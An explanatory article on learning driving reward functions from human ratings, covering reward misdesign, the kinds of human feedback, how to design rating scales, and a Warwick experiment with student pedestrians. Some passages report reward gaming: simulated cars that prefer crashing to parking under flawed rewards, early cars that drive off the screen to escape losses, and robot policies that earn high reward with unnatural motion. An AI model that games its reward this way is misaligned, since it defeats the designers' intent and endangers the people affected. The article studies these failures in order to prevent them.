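# Learning reward functions from human ratings of autonomous vehicle behaviour

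## Reward functions for driving, and what human ratings add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program receives a number after each action and learns to act in ways that increase the total. The formula that produces these numbers is the reward function. In many games, the reward function can be taken from the rules, because they define who wins. Driving has no such rule, so when researchers train a simulated self-driving car this way, someone has to decide how much a saved minute is worth against a frightened cyclist and put that trade-off into the formula.

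Learning a reward function from human ratings is one way to share that decision among more people. People watch the simulated car, or meet it as a pedestrian would, and score its behaviour on a fixed scale. Developers then use the scores to shape the reward function.

### A car at a junction

When a simulated car has to turn left across a junction, the simulator sends the learning program a description of the situation, called the state, several times a second. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The states in those papers range from camera images and overhead maps to just the car's position, heading and speed. For each state, the program outputs an action, usually some mix of steering, throttle and brake. The rule that picks the action is called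 the policy, and it is typically a neural network.

One drive, written out as its sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory. At every step the reward function gives the car a number, and the sum over the trajectory is the return:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here τ is the trajectory, T is the number of states in it, and s and a are the state and action at each step. Training gradually adjusts the policy to increase its average return. Most training programs also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor such as 0.99 for every step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its original value.

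A 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues used a very simple reward function for the junction, which gives the car −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) calculated the total reward for three different drives under this function, without discounting. They assumed that a clean turn takes 4 seconds and that the simulator stops the drive after 20.

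| What the car does | Step penalties | Ending | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely in 4 seconds | 20 × −0.01 = −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked for 20 seconds | 100 × −0.01 = −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway across | 10 × −0.01 = −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The order in the table looks right. Crossing beats waiting, and waiting beats crashing. The trouble starts when the car is unsure of getting across, because training maximises the average. Suppose the car crosses safely with probability p and crashes otherwise. Its average return equals that of the parked car when

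$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1$$

which gives p ≈ 0.835. Under this formula, then, a car that crashes on one crossing in seven scores better than a car that stays where it is.

The time limit also matters. For junctions with a blocked view, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 and left the collision penalty unchanged. A car that stays parked then collects −3. If a clean turn still takes 4 seconds, the same calculation puts the break-even success rate at about 0.65, or roughly one crash in three attempts.

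One fix is to raise the collision penalty, but with the 20-second limit it would have to be about 1,800 instead of 10 to bring the break-even point down to one crash in a thousand crossings. A car at the start of training crashes most of the time, and with a penalty that large it may learn never to set off. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this happening with a reward that contains only a collision penalty. The best strategy is often to stay still, and one standard training algorithm settled on near-zero speed. To address this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive a bit, or starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. That works in principle, though raising the penalty gradually gives the developer a schedule to tune as well as a weight.

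Other reward functions have cruder flaws. The one in the paper that introduced CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress and a little for gaining speed, and takes off 2 points for leaving the lane completely. On Knox and colleagues' reading, it takes off only 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, the same amount the car gains by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores 501, a parked car scores 0 and a car that arrives scores 1,003. A crash lowers the score almost entirely because it ends the drive, so the car misses the points for the other 500 metres.

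Knox and colleagues were able to do this calculation for nine published reward functions, and seven of them gave a higher reward for crashing halfway than for staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing game, where that preference may be reasonable. The researchers also roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

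Competent teams publishing in good venues missed these problems partly because a reward function for driving has to balance so many things. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. These are all in different units, and the right balance may differ between regions and between the people affected. The problems were also missed because of how people design these functions. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum, trained a car on it, looked at the result, and repeatedly adjusted the weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. This checks only one policy from one training algorithm, and the same weights may produce different behaviour on another map or after a longer training run.

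Reading the formula also offers little protection against a bad reward function. In the user study of *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to choose reward functions that would improve a policy. When they saw only the functions, 55% did no better than random choice, although three participants got every choice right.

Later reviews found much the same. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms in driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and found that most papers simply add them up. Where researchers use weights, they often set them by hand. None of the reviewed rewards changed with the driving context, and many left out comfort. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism, and adds that a formula written by a language model still combines everything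 into one number.

Newer systems often take their reward from a standard benchmark, the Predictive Driver Model Score. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026) describes it as a score from 0 to 1 that combines at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. This is much more careful than 1 point per metre, but it still needs tuning. *CARE-Drive* (2026) added a progress term to the score and retrained its planner with different weights on that term. A weight of 1 raised the test result from 88.738 to 88.840 on a 100-point version of the score, and a weight of 2 lowered it to slightly below 88.738. The score also doesn't measure whether a person on the kerb felt safe, though time to collision comes closest.

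Language models have become good at designing reward functions by trial and error. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods on simulated robots rather than cars, the rewards they write typically far surpass human-written ones. Two of the researchers also watched the robots and rated how they moved. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies had earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards earned about as much. Two raters is a tiny study, but by watching the robots they found a problem that was not apparent from the rewards.

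### Four kinds of human input

People can put their judgement into training in several ways. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define the main ones formally. In driving terms they come to this:

- A demonstration shows the behaviour wanted. Someone takes the controls and drives the simulated car across the junction, and the program treats that drive as the one to imitate.
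- A pairwise preference says which of two behaviours is better. Someone sees the car wait for a cyclist in one clip and cut in front of her in another, and picks the first.
- A correction changes a behaviour for the better. Someone watches the car approach a crossing and says "slower".
- A rating scores one behaviour without comparing it with another. Someone crosses in front of the car, finds it alarming, and gives it 2 out of 7.

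Different kinds of human feedback require different skills. Demonstrators must be able to drive. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people giving corrections must be able to imagine what the car should have done. A pedestrian may not know how the car should have steered but still know that it frightened them, which is enough to give a preference or a rating.

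Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons also carry different amounts of information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and examines which weights remain possible after a person gives feedback. Demonstrations and corrections compare only drives that begin in the same situation. Comparisons can involve any two drives, such as one through a busy junction and one on an empty road, and the paper proves that they therefore rule out more weights. The proof assumes every answer is correct, so its result is an upper limit on what real people's answers could achieve.

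*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* starts from the fact that a preference between two options does not show whether both were good or both were bad. A car that is always preferred to a worse car may still be dangerous. A rating does give this information, at least if the person uses the scale consistently. Ratings can also be converted into comparisons. Fifty rated drives yield up to 1,225 pairs, minus any ties, without anyone having to judge the drives two at a time.

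Knox and colleagues remark that people find it hard to score trajectories consistently, but sometimes find it easy to say which of two is better. Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, including merging, motorway and roundabout driving, and found the different kinds competitive with one another. However, their ratings came from a program, which computed each trajectory's true return and sorted the returns into ten equal-width bins, numbered 1 to 10. The result shows that ratings hold enough information to train on when the rater is perfectly consistent, but it provides little evidence about ratings from people who tire over many trials.

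### Two jobs for a rating

Once the scores are in, developers can do two quite different things with them.

Researchers can keep the hand-written formula and use the ratings to set its reward parameters, the few adjustable numbers in the formula. If people keep marking the car down for rushing at the junction, the ratings change the weight on speed but not the terms. An experiment at the University of Warwick, with 124 students acting as pedestrians, worked this way. Because there are few parameters, the method needs few ratings, and anyone can still read the resulting formula. But ratings cannot make the formula account for anything its terms don't measure, such as the car creeping forward while people are crossing.

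Developers can instead use the ratings to train a reward model, a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts reward from what the car did. Such a model might pick up on the creeping even if nobody had named it. But it needs more data, and nobody can easily tell whether it has learned the right thing. Knox and colleagues write that there is no apparent way to check a learned reward without already knowing the true one.

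*DriveReward* (2026) gives some idea of how much errors in a learned reward matter, because its model was trained to predict a known rule-based driving score. In tests where the car's own moves affected what happened next, a policy trained on the predictions did worse than one trained on the rule itself. When the target is human judgement, there is no such rule to check the model against. Some simple tests are still possible, such as checking whether a learned reward scores a parked car above or below one that crashes halfway.

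### Why the car is simulated

This work is done almost entirely in simulators because, as Delavari and colleagues explain, training there is safe, controlled and scalable. Simulators also make it possible to collect ratings of dangerous driving. People have to experience a near miss to rate how bad it feels, and no ethics committee would approve putting volunteers at risk from a partly trained car. A simulator can stage both near misses and crashes, so the ratings can cover the dangerous end of the scale, where the hand-written formulas were most wrong.

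In a simulator, a developer can also freeze a policy and have a hundred people rate it, so that any differences in their scores are not due to changes in the car. The encounters may still differ, because when participants control the pedestrian, the same policy produces a different trajectory for each of them. The simulator cannot reproduce the danger of a real street. Participants who know that the car is a picture on a screen may forgive behaviour that they would not forgive on a real street, and a reward learned from their scores will reflect that leniency.

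Knox and colleagues briefly consider averaging passengers' end-of-ride scores to form one term of the reward, but hesitate because surveys rely on biased self-report. Anyone who wants to train a car on people's scores faces the same concern, and must work out how to ask for meaningful ratings, how to turn them into a reward, and how to account for people using the scale differently, since one person's 5 may be another's 3.

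## How to design a rating of driving behaviour

*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* defines a rating formally. A person watches a single segment σ of a trajectory, k steps long, and places it in one of n classes:

$$\sigma = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_k, a_k) \;\mapsto\; c \in \{0, 1, \dots, n-1\}$$

On a scale with n classes, class 0 is the worst and class n − 1 is the best. Researchers can also label the classes with words. For example, on a four-class scale, 0 can mean "very bad" and 3 "very good".

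This definition does not require the steps between classes to be equal. On a seven-point safety scale, the step from 1 to 2 might separate a collision from a near miss, while the step from 5 to 6 separates a slightly abrupt stop from a gentle one. Statisticians call a scale ordinal when only the order of its points has meaning, and interval when equal steps also represent equal differences. A developer who averages ratings treats them as interval data, whether or not the raters intended equal steps.

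### Ratings and graded comparisons

A number on a slider can look like a rating without being one. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two trajectories, P and Q, and asked them to mark on a slider how much better one was than the other. They call the answer scale feedback. It runs from −1, a strong preference for Q, to 1, a strong preference for P, and 0 means no preference. They assume that a person who makes no errors would set the slider to

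$$\psi = \frac{r(P) - r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

and leave it at the end when this value goes past 1 or −1. Here r(P) is the reward that P deserves in that person's eyes, and δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that largest difference it takes to push the slider all the way.

If αδ is 10, two pleasant drives worth 9 and 4 put the slider at 0.5, and so do two frightening drives worth −4 and −9, because both pairs differ by 5. Unlike a plain preference, the slider records how much better the first drive is, but it doesn't record whether either drive was good. Someone rating the four drives one at a time could put two near the top of the scale and two near the bottom.

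Ratings can also miss small differences between clips. Say that two cars stop for the same pedestrian, one 2 metres away and the other 1.5 metres, and a rater gives both 6 out of 7. Shown the two stops together, the same person might well prefer the first. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its method learns a less refined reward than preferences could give, because it doesn't try to separate clips with the same rating. It suggests collecting ratings first, to learn roughly which behaviour is good or bad, and then preferences for the finer distinctions.

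The amount of detail lost depends on the number of classes and on how raters use them. If raters spread fifty drives evenly over two classes, 600 of the 1,225 pairs are ties. With seven classes 154 are ties, and with twelve only 80. But if raters split 40 of the drives evenly between the top two points of a seven-point scale and spread the other ten evenly over the five lower points, 385 pairs are ties, about as many as on an evenly used three-point scale.

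Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a three-way choice of "better", "worse" or "about equal" in a driving simulation with 71 made-up sets of preferences. They measured how closely the learned reward weights matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. When the program chose its questions to be as informative as possible, the match after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way choice. The researchers then had 32 people, in two experiments, teach a real robot how to serve a drink. Learning from slider answers gave better predictions of answers held back for testing, although in the main test those were slider answers too. People found the three-way choice slightly easier, and they didn't like the robot's final behaviour significantly more when it had learned from the slider.

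The slider moved in steps of 0.1. Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues assumed that people's answers would vary around their true preference with a standard deviation of 0.35, or three to four steps, so much of the slider's precision is probably lost to noise.

### Speed and effort

In the user study for *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, people gave an average of 14.03 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 pairwise preferences. The 20 participants had no experience of the tasks. Each trained one of three simulated robots (a runner, a swimmer or a hopper), spending 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving preferences, in random order. For the runner and the swimmer, whose performance the researchers could measure, training on ratings worked about as well as training on preferences, or better. Participants found ratings less demanding but were evenly split on which method they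 liked more.

The clips in the robot study were only one to two seconds long, and there were only two classes, so every rating was in effect a yes or a no. Driving clips need to be longer. If people take as long to decide as they did in the robot study and only the viewing time grows, to 10 seconds a clip, a rating takes roughly 13 seconds. A preference takes roughly 15 seconds if the two clips run side by side and 24 if they run one after the other. Ratings therefore lose most of their speed advantage when people watch two videos at once. They keep it when the rater is a pedestrian who walks out in front of the car, because a person can only experience one encounter at a time.

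*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) measured how much effort people needed to give ratings. Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. The researchers added a standard workload survey, scored from 1 (low) to 7 (high), partway through the study, so the first three participants never completed it. The mean score was 2.05, from at most five people. Nobody in the study gave preferences, so it does not show whether rating takes less effort than giving preferences. Seven of the eight participants worked in computing or AI, three of them in reinforcement learning.

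Neither study is strong evidence of how much effort it takes to rate a car. The researchers told participants what the robots were supposed to do, such as run to the right as fast as possible, and a hopper that falls over has plainly failed. People judging a car have to work out for themselves what it should have done. Watching a car nearly hit someone forty times in an hour may also upset them, and workload scores from people rating a hopping robot would not show this.

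### A driving dataset built on comparisons

Driving researchers have also collected comparisons instead of ratings. *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021) is a large example, with 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Sixty-five people, recruited on an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched videos of the car going through the same scenario in two ways and picked the one that showed more reasonable driving. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. To qualify, they needed a good record on the marketplace and more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, and they had to pass a test made of easy pairs. These requirements probably improved the answers, but they also left out people who know traffic mainly as pedestrians.

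The researchers turned the answers into a score for each drive using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. The model gives each drive a positive score s so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

This works only within one scenario. Nobody compared drives through different scenarios, so their scores have no common zero and cannot be used to tell whether the best drive at a difficult junction was safer than the worst one on a quiet street. Ratings could have made that comparison possible, provided that people used the scale in the same way throughout. They would also have required about a third as many answers, since having 24 people rate each of the 576 drives takes 13,824.

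Raters can say which of two drives is more reasonable without a scale, labels or agreement on what a 4 means. The simulation caused more problems than the question did. The researchers write that people find comfort and speed hard to judge from a simulation, and that the videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something. The dataset also covers only sunny weather, with no traffic lights or cyclists, and the other road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does.

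### How much driving to show

The first decision in designing a rating is how much driving it should cover. In the robot study of Kharyal and colleagues, clips of 50 simulation steps were too short to judge the hopper, so they allowed up to 200. Franssen, van der Spek and Martens (2026), in *Dissociating certainty and uncertainty for passengers of autonomous vehicles*, piloted videos filmed from the passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi and settled on 10 seconds. Five seconds was too short for people to feel uncertain about what the car would do, and beyond 10 seconds they lost focus. Only five people took part in the pilot, and passively watching traffic on a six-lane road is probably duller than crossing one, so 10 seconds is only a starting point for other designs.

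The longer the stretch of driving being rated, the harder it is to tell which behaviour the rating refers to. If the simulator runs at five steps a second, a 10-second clip has 50 steps and a 12-minute drive has 3,600. With a single score for the whole drive, the learning program has to infer which of those steps influenced the rater. A short clip narrows that down, but it can also leave out the cause of the behaviour it shows.

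Raters can also score a drive continuously. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) put 31 people in a driving simulator for two fully automated drives of 11 to 12 minutes. Throughout each drive, participants held a lever and pressed it harder the more uncomfortable they felt, which gave a reading from 0 to 100. They also rated their trust in the car from 1 to 10 after each event, such as a pedestrian crossing or a truck overtaking, and after some uneventful stretches. The lever readings show when discomfort rose, but people take time to react, so anyone training a reward on them has to decide how far back to shift each reading.

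For now, developers still have to ask people about their discomfort, because bodily signals predict it poorly. Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict the lever readings from heart rate, gaze and facial expression, and their best model explained about 17% of the variation. Another simulator study has its result in its title, *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025).

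### One score or several

A designer can ask for one overall score or for separate scores on aspects such as speed, position and steering. Separate scores show the developer what to fix. If the car gets 6 for speed and 2 for steering, the steering term needs attention. But somebody then has to choose weights to combine the scores, the same problem that made hand-written reward functions go wrong. With an overall score, each rater weighs the aspects in their own way, and nobody can see how.

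Separate scores also encourage people to judge each aspect as if the others did not matter. *DriveCritic* (2025) shows this problem in a rule-based score that checks lane keeping, progress and other aspects one by one. Among real human drives that scored badly, some received zero for lane keeping because the driver moved over briefly to get around a stopped vehicle, and others lost points for progress because the driver was sensibly careful. A person scoring lane position separately might also mark down the first group, even while thinking those drivers did the right thing. Asking for an overall score as well helps, because a low position score with a high overall score means the rater saw a good reason for the driver's position. In Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), trained raters consider five aspects, score trajectories from 0 to 10, and can take off extra points when several faults occur together.

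### Where the rater stands

A rater can be a pedestrian in the scene, a passenger, an onlooker or a trained assessor, and each has different information. A passenger feels the braking, while a pedestrian sees the car coming and doesn't know whether it will stop. An onlooker with a view from above may see that there was plenty of room, which neither of the others could know. Trained assessors are likely to be more consistent because they share instructions, but their scores reflect those instructions as much as anyone's experience of the car.

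The evidence on whether a rater's role changes the score is mixed. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) used a real automated car at a crossing and had 32 people take both roles. Gentler braking raised their confidence in both roles, and the order in which they took the roles made no significant difference. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) surveyed riders, drivers and pedestrians about an automated shuttle and found clear differences between the three groups, whose attitudes also changed after test rides. These results are compatible. Pedestrians and passengers both like gentle braking, so a study that varies only the braking will find that they agree. Disagreement is more likely when the same behaviour benefits one person and inconveniences another, as when the car slows down for a pedestrian, who feels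 safer, but the passenger arrives late.

One way to test whether a rater's role affects the ratings is to split the raters by role and keep everything else the same. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) did so with sketches of an automated golf cart moving among pedestrians. The survey assigned each person the role of pedestrian or passenger, and everyone judged the safety of the same two to five behaviours in each of nine situations. Since nobody played both roles, people could not adjust their answers in one role to match their answers in the other. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, so the survey needs more people.

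A rater's role also limits which questions they can answer. An onlooker can say whether the car looked safe but can only guess whether the ride was comfortable. A pedestrian has no basis for rating comfort inside the car but can say whether the car's behaviour felt safe, which is what participants rated in the Warwick experiment.

### The wording of the question

Raters tend to give similar answers when asked whether driving is "safe", "comfortable" or "good", but these are different questions. In the simulator study of Bhalla and colleagues, people who reported more trust also reported less discomfort, with a correlation of −0.73 on the first drive and −0.97 on the second, which suggests that either question would have ranked people in much the same order. But most of the driving was calm. A car that slips smoothly through a small gap could be comfortable but unsafe, and the rating of that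 drive would depend heavily on which word the question used.

Reversing a question can change the answers. Franssen and colleagues had 1,437 people from 84 countries watch ten clips twice. Each clip ended just before the robotaxi changed lanes. People used a slider to rate how certain they would feel about the lane change in one viewing, and how uncertain in the other. If the two words were exact opposites, a rise of 10 points in certainty would go with a fall of 10 points in uncertainty. The actual fall was 3.2 points. The researchers conclude that people can feel both at once, and that each needs its own scale.

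Careless slider placement is another possible explanation, because it weakens the link between any two of a person's answers, even when the questions are exact opposites. Each person rated each clip only once with each wording, so the study cannot separate carelessness from a real difference in meaning. The averages suggest that carelessness played a large part. For each of the ten clips, the mean certainty and the mean uncertainty add up to between 94 and 102, close to the 100 that exact opposites would give. A developer who averages over many people could therefore probably use either wording. Adapting the car to one person requires more care, because a single answer to either question gives little information.

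### Points and anchors

Rating scales usually have five or seven points, and a little evidence supports staying near that range. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* tested every number of rating classes from two to eight, with one of the paper's authors training a simulated runner three times for each. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The researchers think that people struggle to give each point on a long scale a distinct meaning and so rate inconsistently. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes from one person who knew the purpose of the experiment. The paper also used ratings from a program, which was perfectly consistent. With those ratings, more classes helped a walking robot and hurt a four-legged one, so the best number depends on the task as well as the rater.

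Kharyal and colleagues let each rater choose how many classes to use. The eight raters used between 4 and 12, averaging a little over six on both tasks. They spread the clips unevenly, and some put only one clip in some of their classes. Choosing the number of classes suits the raters, but a 4 can then be the top of one person's scale and near the bottom of another's.

In driving, the larger problem is that most scores land at the favourable end of the scale. Bhalla and colleagues found this with trust and comfort ratings in a simulator study, and they warn that models trained on those ratings may be less sensitive to low trust and high discomfort. This matters a great deal for a reward function, because the rare bad drives are the most important ones to score correctly. It would help to stage more bad drives, or to add points at the bad end of the scale rather than the top. Kharyal and colleagues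 do the latter in their training method, which splits poor behaviour into fine classes at the start, when the robot does little else, and merges those classes once better behaviour appears.

An anchor is a word or example that fixes what a point on the scale means. Anchors make ratings more consistent, but they also put the researchers' opinions into the data. Kharyal and colleagues told their raters that the worst behaviour was a hopper falling over immediately and the best was several hops in a row, with a single hop in between. That is harmless for a hopping robot, but if the lowest point on a driving scale is labelled "leaves the road", raters must give the lowest rating to every car that leaves the road, whatever the reason. Labelling only the two ends, "very unsafe" and "very safe", lets raters judge such cases themselves but leaves the middle of the scale vague.

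Numbers can act as anchors too, because people tend to be drawn towards a number they have just seen. Franssen and colleagues therefore showed no numbers on their slider, though it still recorded a value from 0 to 100.

Raters can also reach the end of the scale too early. A rater may give 1 out of 7 to a car that brakes late, and then see one that doesn't brake at all. On a fixed scale, both drives get the same score, unless the researchers first show raters the full range of behaviour, for example in a practice round that includes a crash. Kharyal and colleagues instead let raters give a score below the scale in such cases, such as −1. This keeps the order correct, and their method uses only the order.

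### The order of trials

Someone's fortieth rating may not mean the same as their first, because people tire and get used to the car. In the crossing study with the real vehicle, 24 of the 32 participants said afterwards that they felt more confident meeting an automated car on foot than before, and one felt less confident. If a developer improves the car during a session while people's confidence is also growing, the rise in ratings will overstate the effect of the improvement.

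Showing the drives in a random order spreads the effect out, so that no single drive benefits from coming late. This isn't possible when the car changes in response to the ratings, because the order is then part of the method. Researchers can instead bring back an unchanged car at intervals, as in the Warwick experiment, every ten trials. Suppose a person gives that car 3 at the start and 5 at the end. The two extra points must come from the person or from chance differences between the two encounters. Subtracting 2 from the later ratings would assume that a step at the bottom of the scale is as large as a step at the top. With ordinal ratings it is safer to compare each new car only with the most recent showing of the unchanged one.

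Kharyal and colleagues encouraged people to skip a clip when they were not confident in their judgement. This probably removes some noise, but in driving it would also remove many of the hard cases, where people hesitate because the car had no good option.

### A car mounts the verge

Suppose that a child runs out from between parked cars. The automated car swerves onto the grass verge, misses the child and comes to a stop with nobody hurt. A second car, in the same situation, stays in its lane, brakes too late and hits the child. A third has slowed down before it reaches the parked cars, and stops in its lane. One rater might score the three drives like this, from 1 to 7 (the numbers are invented):

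| Drive | Safety | Road position | Smoothness | Sum of the three | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounts the verge, misses the child | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Stays in lane, hits the child | 1 | 7 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Slows early, stops in lane | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 | 7 |

Each aspect score is reasonable, but their sum ranks hitting the child above driving on the grass. To reverse that order, safety has to count more than 1.4 times as much as each of the other two aspects. This is easy to correct here only because the table shows which drives to check. The overall scores put the three drives in the right order without any weights, but they don't show why the rater gave a 5. The same rater might also give a 5 to a dull drive with one late stop.

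In a pairwise comparison between the first two drives, nearly everyone would presumably pick the verge and move the slider of Wilde and colleagues all the way to that end. That answer is right, but it could mislead a developer who had only those two drives, because it doesn't show that the car should have slowed down earlier. Adding the third drive solves this, if somebody thinks of including it. Models trained on comparisons can also misjudge collisions. In one case in *The Reasonable Crowd*, two of the models trained on the crowd's choices rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, even though about 14% of the pairs contained a collision. The hand-written rulebook in the same study could not make that mistake, because it puts avoiding collisions with pedestrians above every other rule. Its rule about staying on the road has a lower priority, so the rulebook would also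 favour the verge.

The rating of a car that swerves onto the verge to avoid a child depends heavily on the design. If the clip is two seconds long and starts at the swerve, raters may never see the child, and they will then give the lowest score because the car seems to drive onto the grass for no reason. If the clip starts 10 seconds earlier, some raters will notice that the car was going too fast past the parked cars and mark it down for that. If the question is about comfort, a passenger will probably give a 1. If the lowest anchor on the scale is "leaves the road", every rater has to give a 1.

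The rater's role matters for the swerve, though it did not for gentle braking, because swerving moves the danger from the child to the passenger or to anyone standing on the grass. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* put 184 people in virtual reality dilemmas of this kind as passengers, pedestrians or observers. The researchers expected people to be less accepting of an action that endangered their own character. In experiments reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who took the pedestrian's point of view were more willing to sacrifice the passenger than people who took the passenger's. But when two or more pedestrians were in danger, most people in both groups wanted the car to save them. If a developer uses only pedestrians as raters, driving onto the verge will probably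 score higher than it would with passengers, and the car will then learn to swerve more readily.

*The Reasonable Crowd* recommends asking people to comment after each answer, and for drives like this one a comment may be more useful than another scale. Two raters might both give the verge drive a 2, with one writing "it was going too fast past the parked cars" and the other "there could have been someone on the grass". The first comment is about the car's speed several seconds before the swerve, and the second is about the swerve itself. A developer with only the scores would make the same change to the reward for both.

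## Choosing reward parameters directly from ratings

A developer who already has a reasonable hand-written reward function may only need human ratings to set its parameters. Richard Fox and Elliot Ludvig tried this at the University of Warwick in an experiment published in 2024. Students steered a cartoon pedestrian across a road in front of a simulated car, then rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering. These ratings determined which car the students met next.

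The experiment followed a survey that Fox describes on a university web page. In that survey, 136 people judged versions of a car that had been trained in a different simulator and lost slightly different amounts of reward for getting close to a pedestrian. Fox then wanted people to control the pedestrian themselves, partly to see whether they would take advantage of the car. If a car always gives way, a pedestrian can step out in front of it at no risk.

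### The car and its reward

The simulated street is a grid of 640 by 480 pixels. At each time step the car can stay where it is or move 1, 2 or 3 pixels in one of eight directions, which makes 25 actions. The pedestrian moves at most 2 pixels per step, so a fast enough car can always get out of the way. The car receives only the outlines of itself and the pedestrian as rectangles and the coordinates of its destination, not the picture that the students see. Fox and Ludvig trained it with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. The car takes the action with the highest estimate.

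The basic reward at each step has three terms:

$$r = \frac{v}{v_{max}} + \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{\delta_{max}}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{2\pi}\right) - 3$$

Here v is the car's speed, δ is the distance left to its destination, and Δ is its latest change in heading, in radians. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and 1 is best. A car halfway to its destination that moves 2 pixels while turning 45 degrees gets 0.67 + 0.5 + 0.875 − 3, or about −0.96.

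Because the reward is never above 0, the car loses reward at nearly every step and does better by finishing quickly. Arriving earns a bonus that cancels the losses of an ideal drive. Hitting the pedestrian ends the drive with a penalty that Fox and Ludvig write as minus infinity. The early cars avoided further losses by driving off the edge of the screen. Knox and colleagues found similar loopholes in other driving rewards. Fox and Ludvig closed this one by blocking every action that would take the car off the screen, without changing the reward.

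None of the three terms involves the pedestrian, who appears only in the collision penalty. If a student scores the car's position as very unsafe because it passed within a few pixels of them, the score therefore changes how strongly the destination attracts the car. The ratings cannot directly make the car keep its distance, although the cars in the earlier survey lost reward for getting too close.

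### From one rating to the next car

To make the reward adjustable, Fox and Ludvig raise each term to its own exponent, θ. Writing the three terms as r with the subscripts v, δ and Δ, the adjusted reward is

$$U = \left(r_v^{\theta_v} - 1\right) + \left(r_\delta^{\theta_\delta} - 1\right) + \left(r_\Delta^{\theta_\Delta} - 1\right)$$

Students score each aspect from −3 (very unsafe) to +3 (very safe). A rule then divides this range into five equal bands, with boundaries at ±0.6 and ±1.8, and gives each band a parameter from −2 to 2. The speed score sets the parameter of the speed term, the position score that of the distance term, and the steering score that of the heading term.

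Suppose a student rates the base car, which drives towards its destination but wobbles, and gives +1 for speed, −1 for position and −3 for steering. The parameters become 1, −1 and −2, and the student next sees a car already trained with them. The student gives this second car +3 for speed, 0 for position and −1 for steering, so the third car has parameters 2, 0 and −1. A score of +2 for speed would have led to the same third car, because +2 and +3 both fall in the top band. Likewise, −2 and −3 give the same parameter.

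A five-point scale from −2 to 2 would have had a zero in the middle, contrary to what Fox and Ludvig write, and its points would have matched the five parameters one to one. Using seven points does no harm, since the extra distinctions remain available for the analysis, but the car never responds to them.

Five values for each of three parameters give 125 possible cars. Fox and Ludvig trained all of them in advance, each from the base car for a fixed number of episodes, because people would not wait for a car to retrain between trials. This works for three parameters, but a fourth would require 625 cars and a fifth 3,125.

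The rule sets the parameters from the latest scores alone, regardless of the current car's parameters, so it can replace a car that people like. If a student gives +3 for everything to the car with parameters −1, 0 and 1, the next car has parameters 2, 2 and 2. That is the only one of the 125 cars that can earn top scores and stay. The rule can also keep a car that people dislike. If the car with parameters −2, −2 and −2 gets −3 for everything, the rule selects it again.

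### Checking the formula

The formula Fox and Ludvig print cannot be exactly what they intended. They write that a parameter of 0 gives back the basic reward and that higher ratings raise the reward. But any number raised to the power 0 is 1, so a parameter of 0 makes the whole term 1 − 1 = 0, whatever the car does. A parameter of 1 gives back the basic reward.

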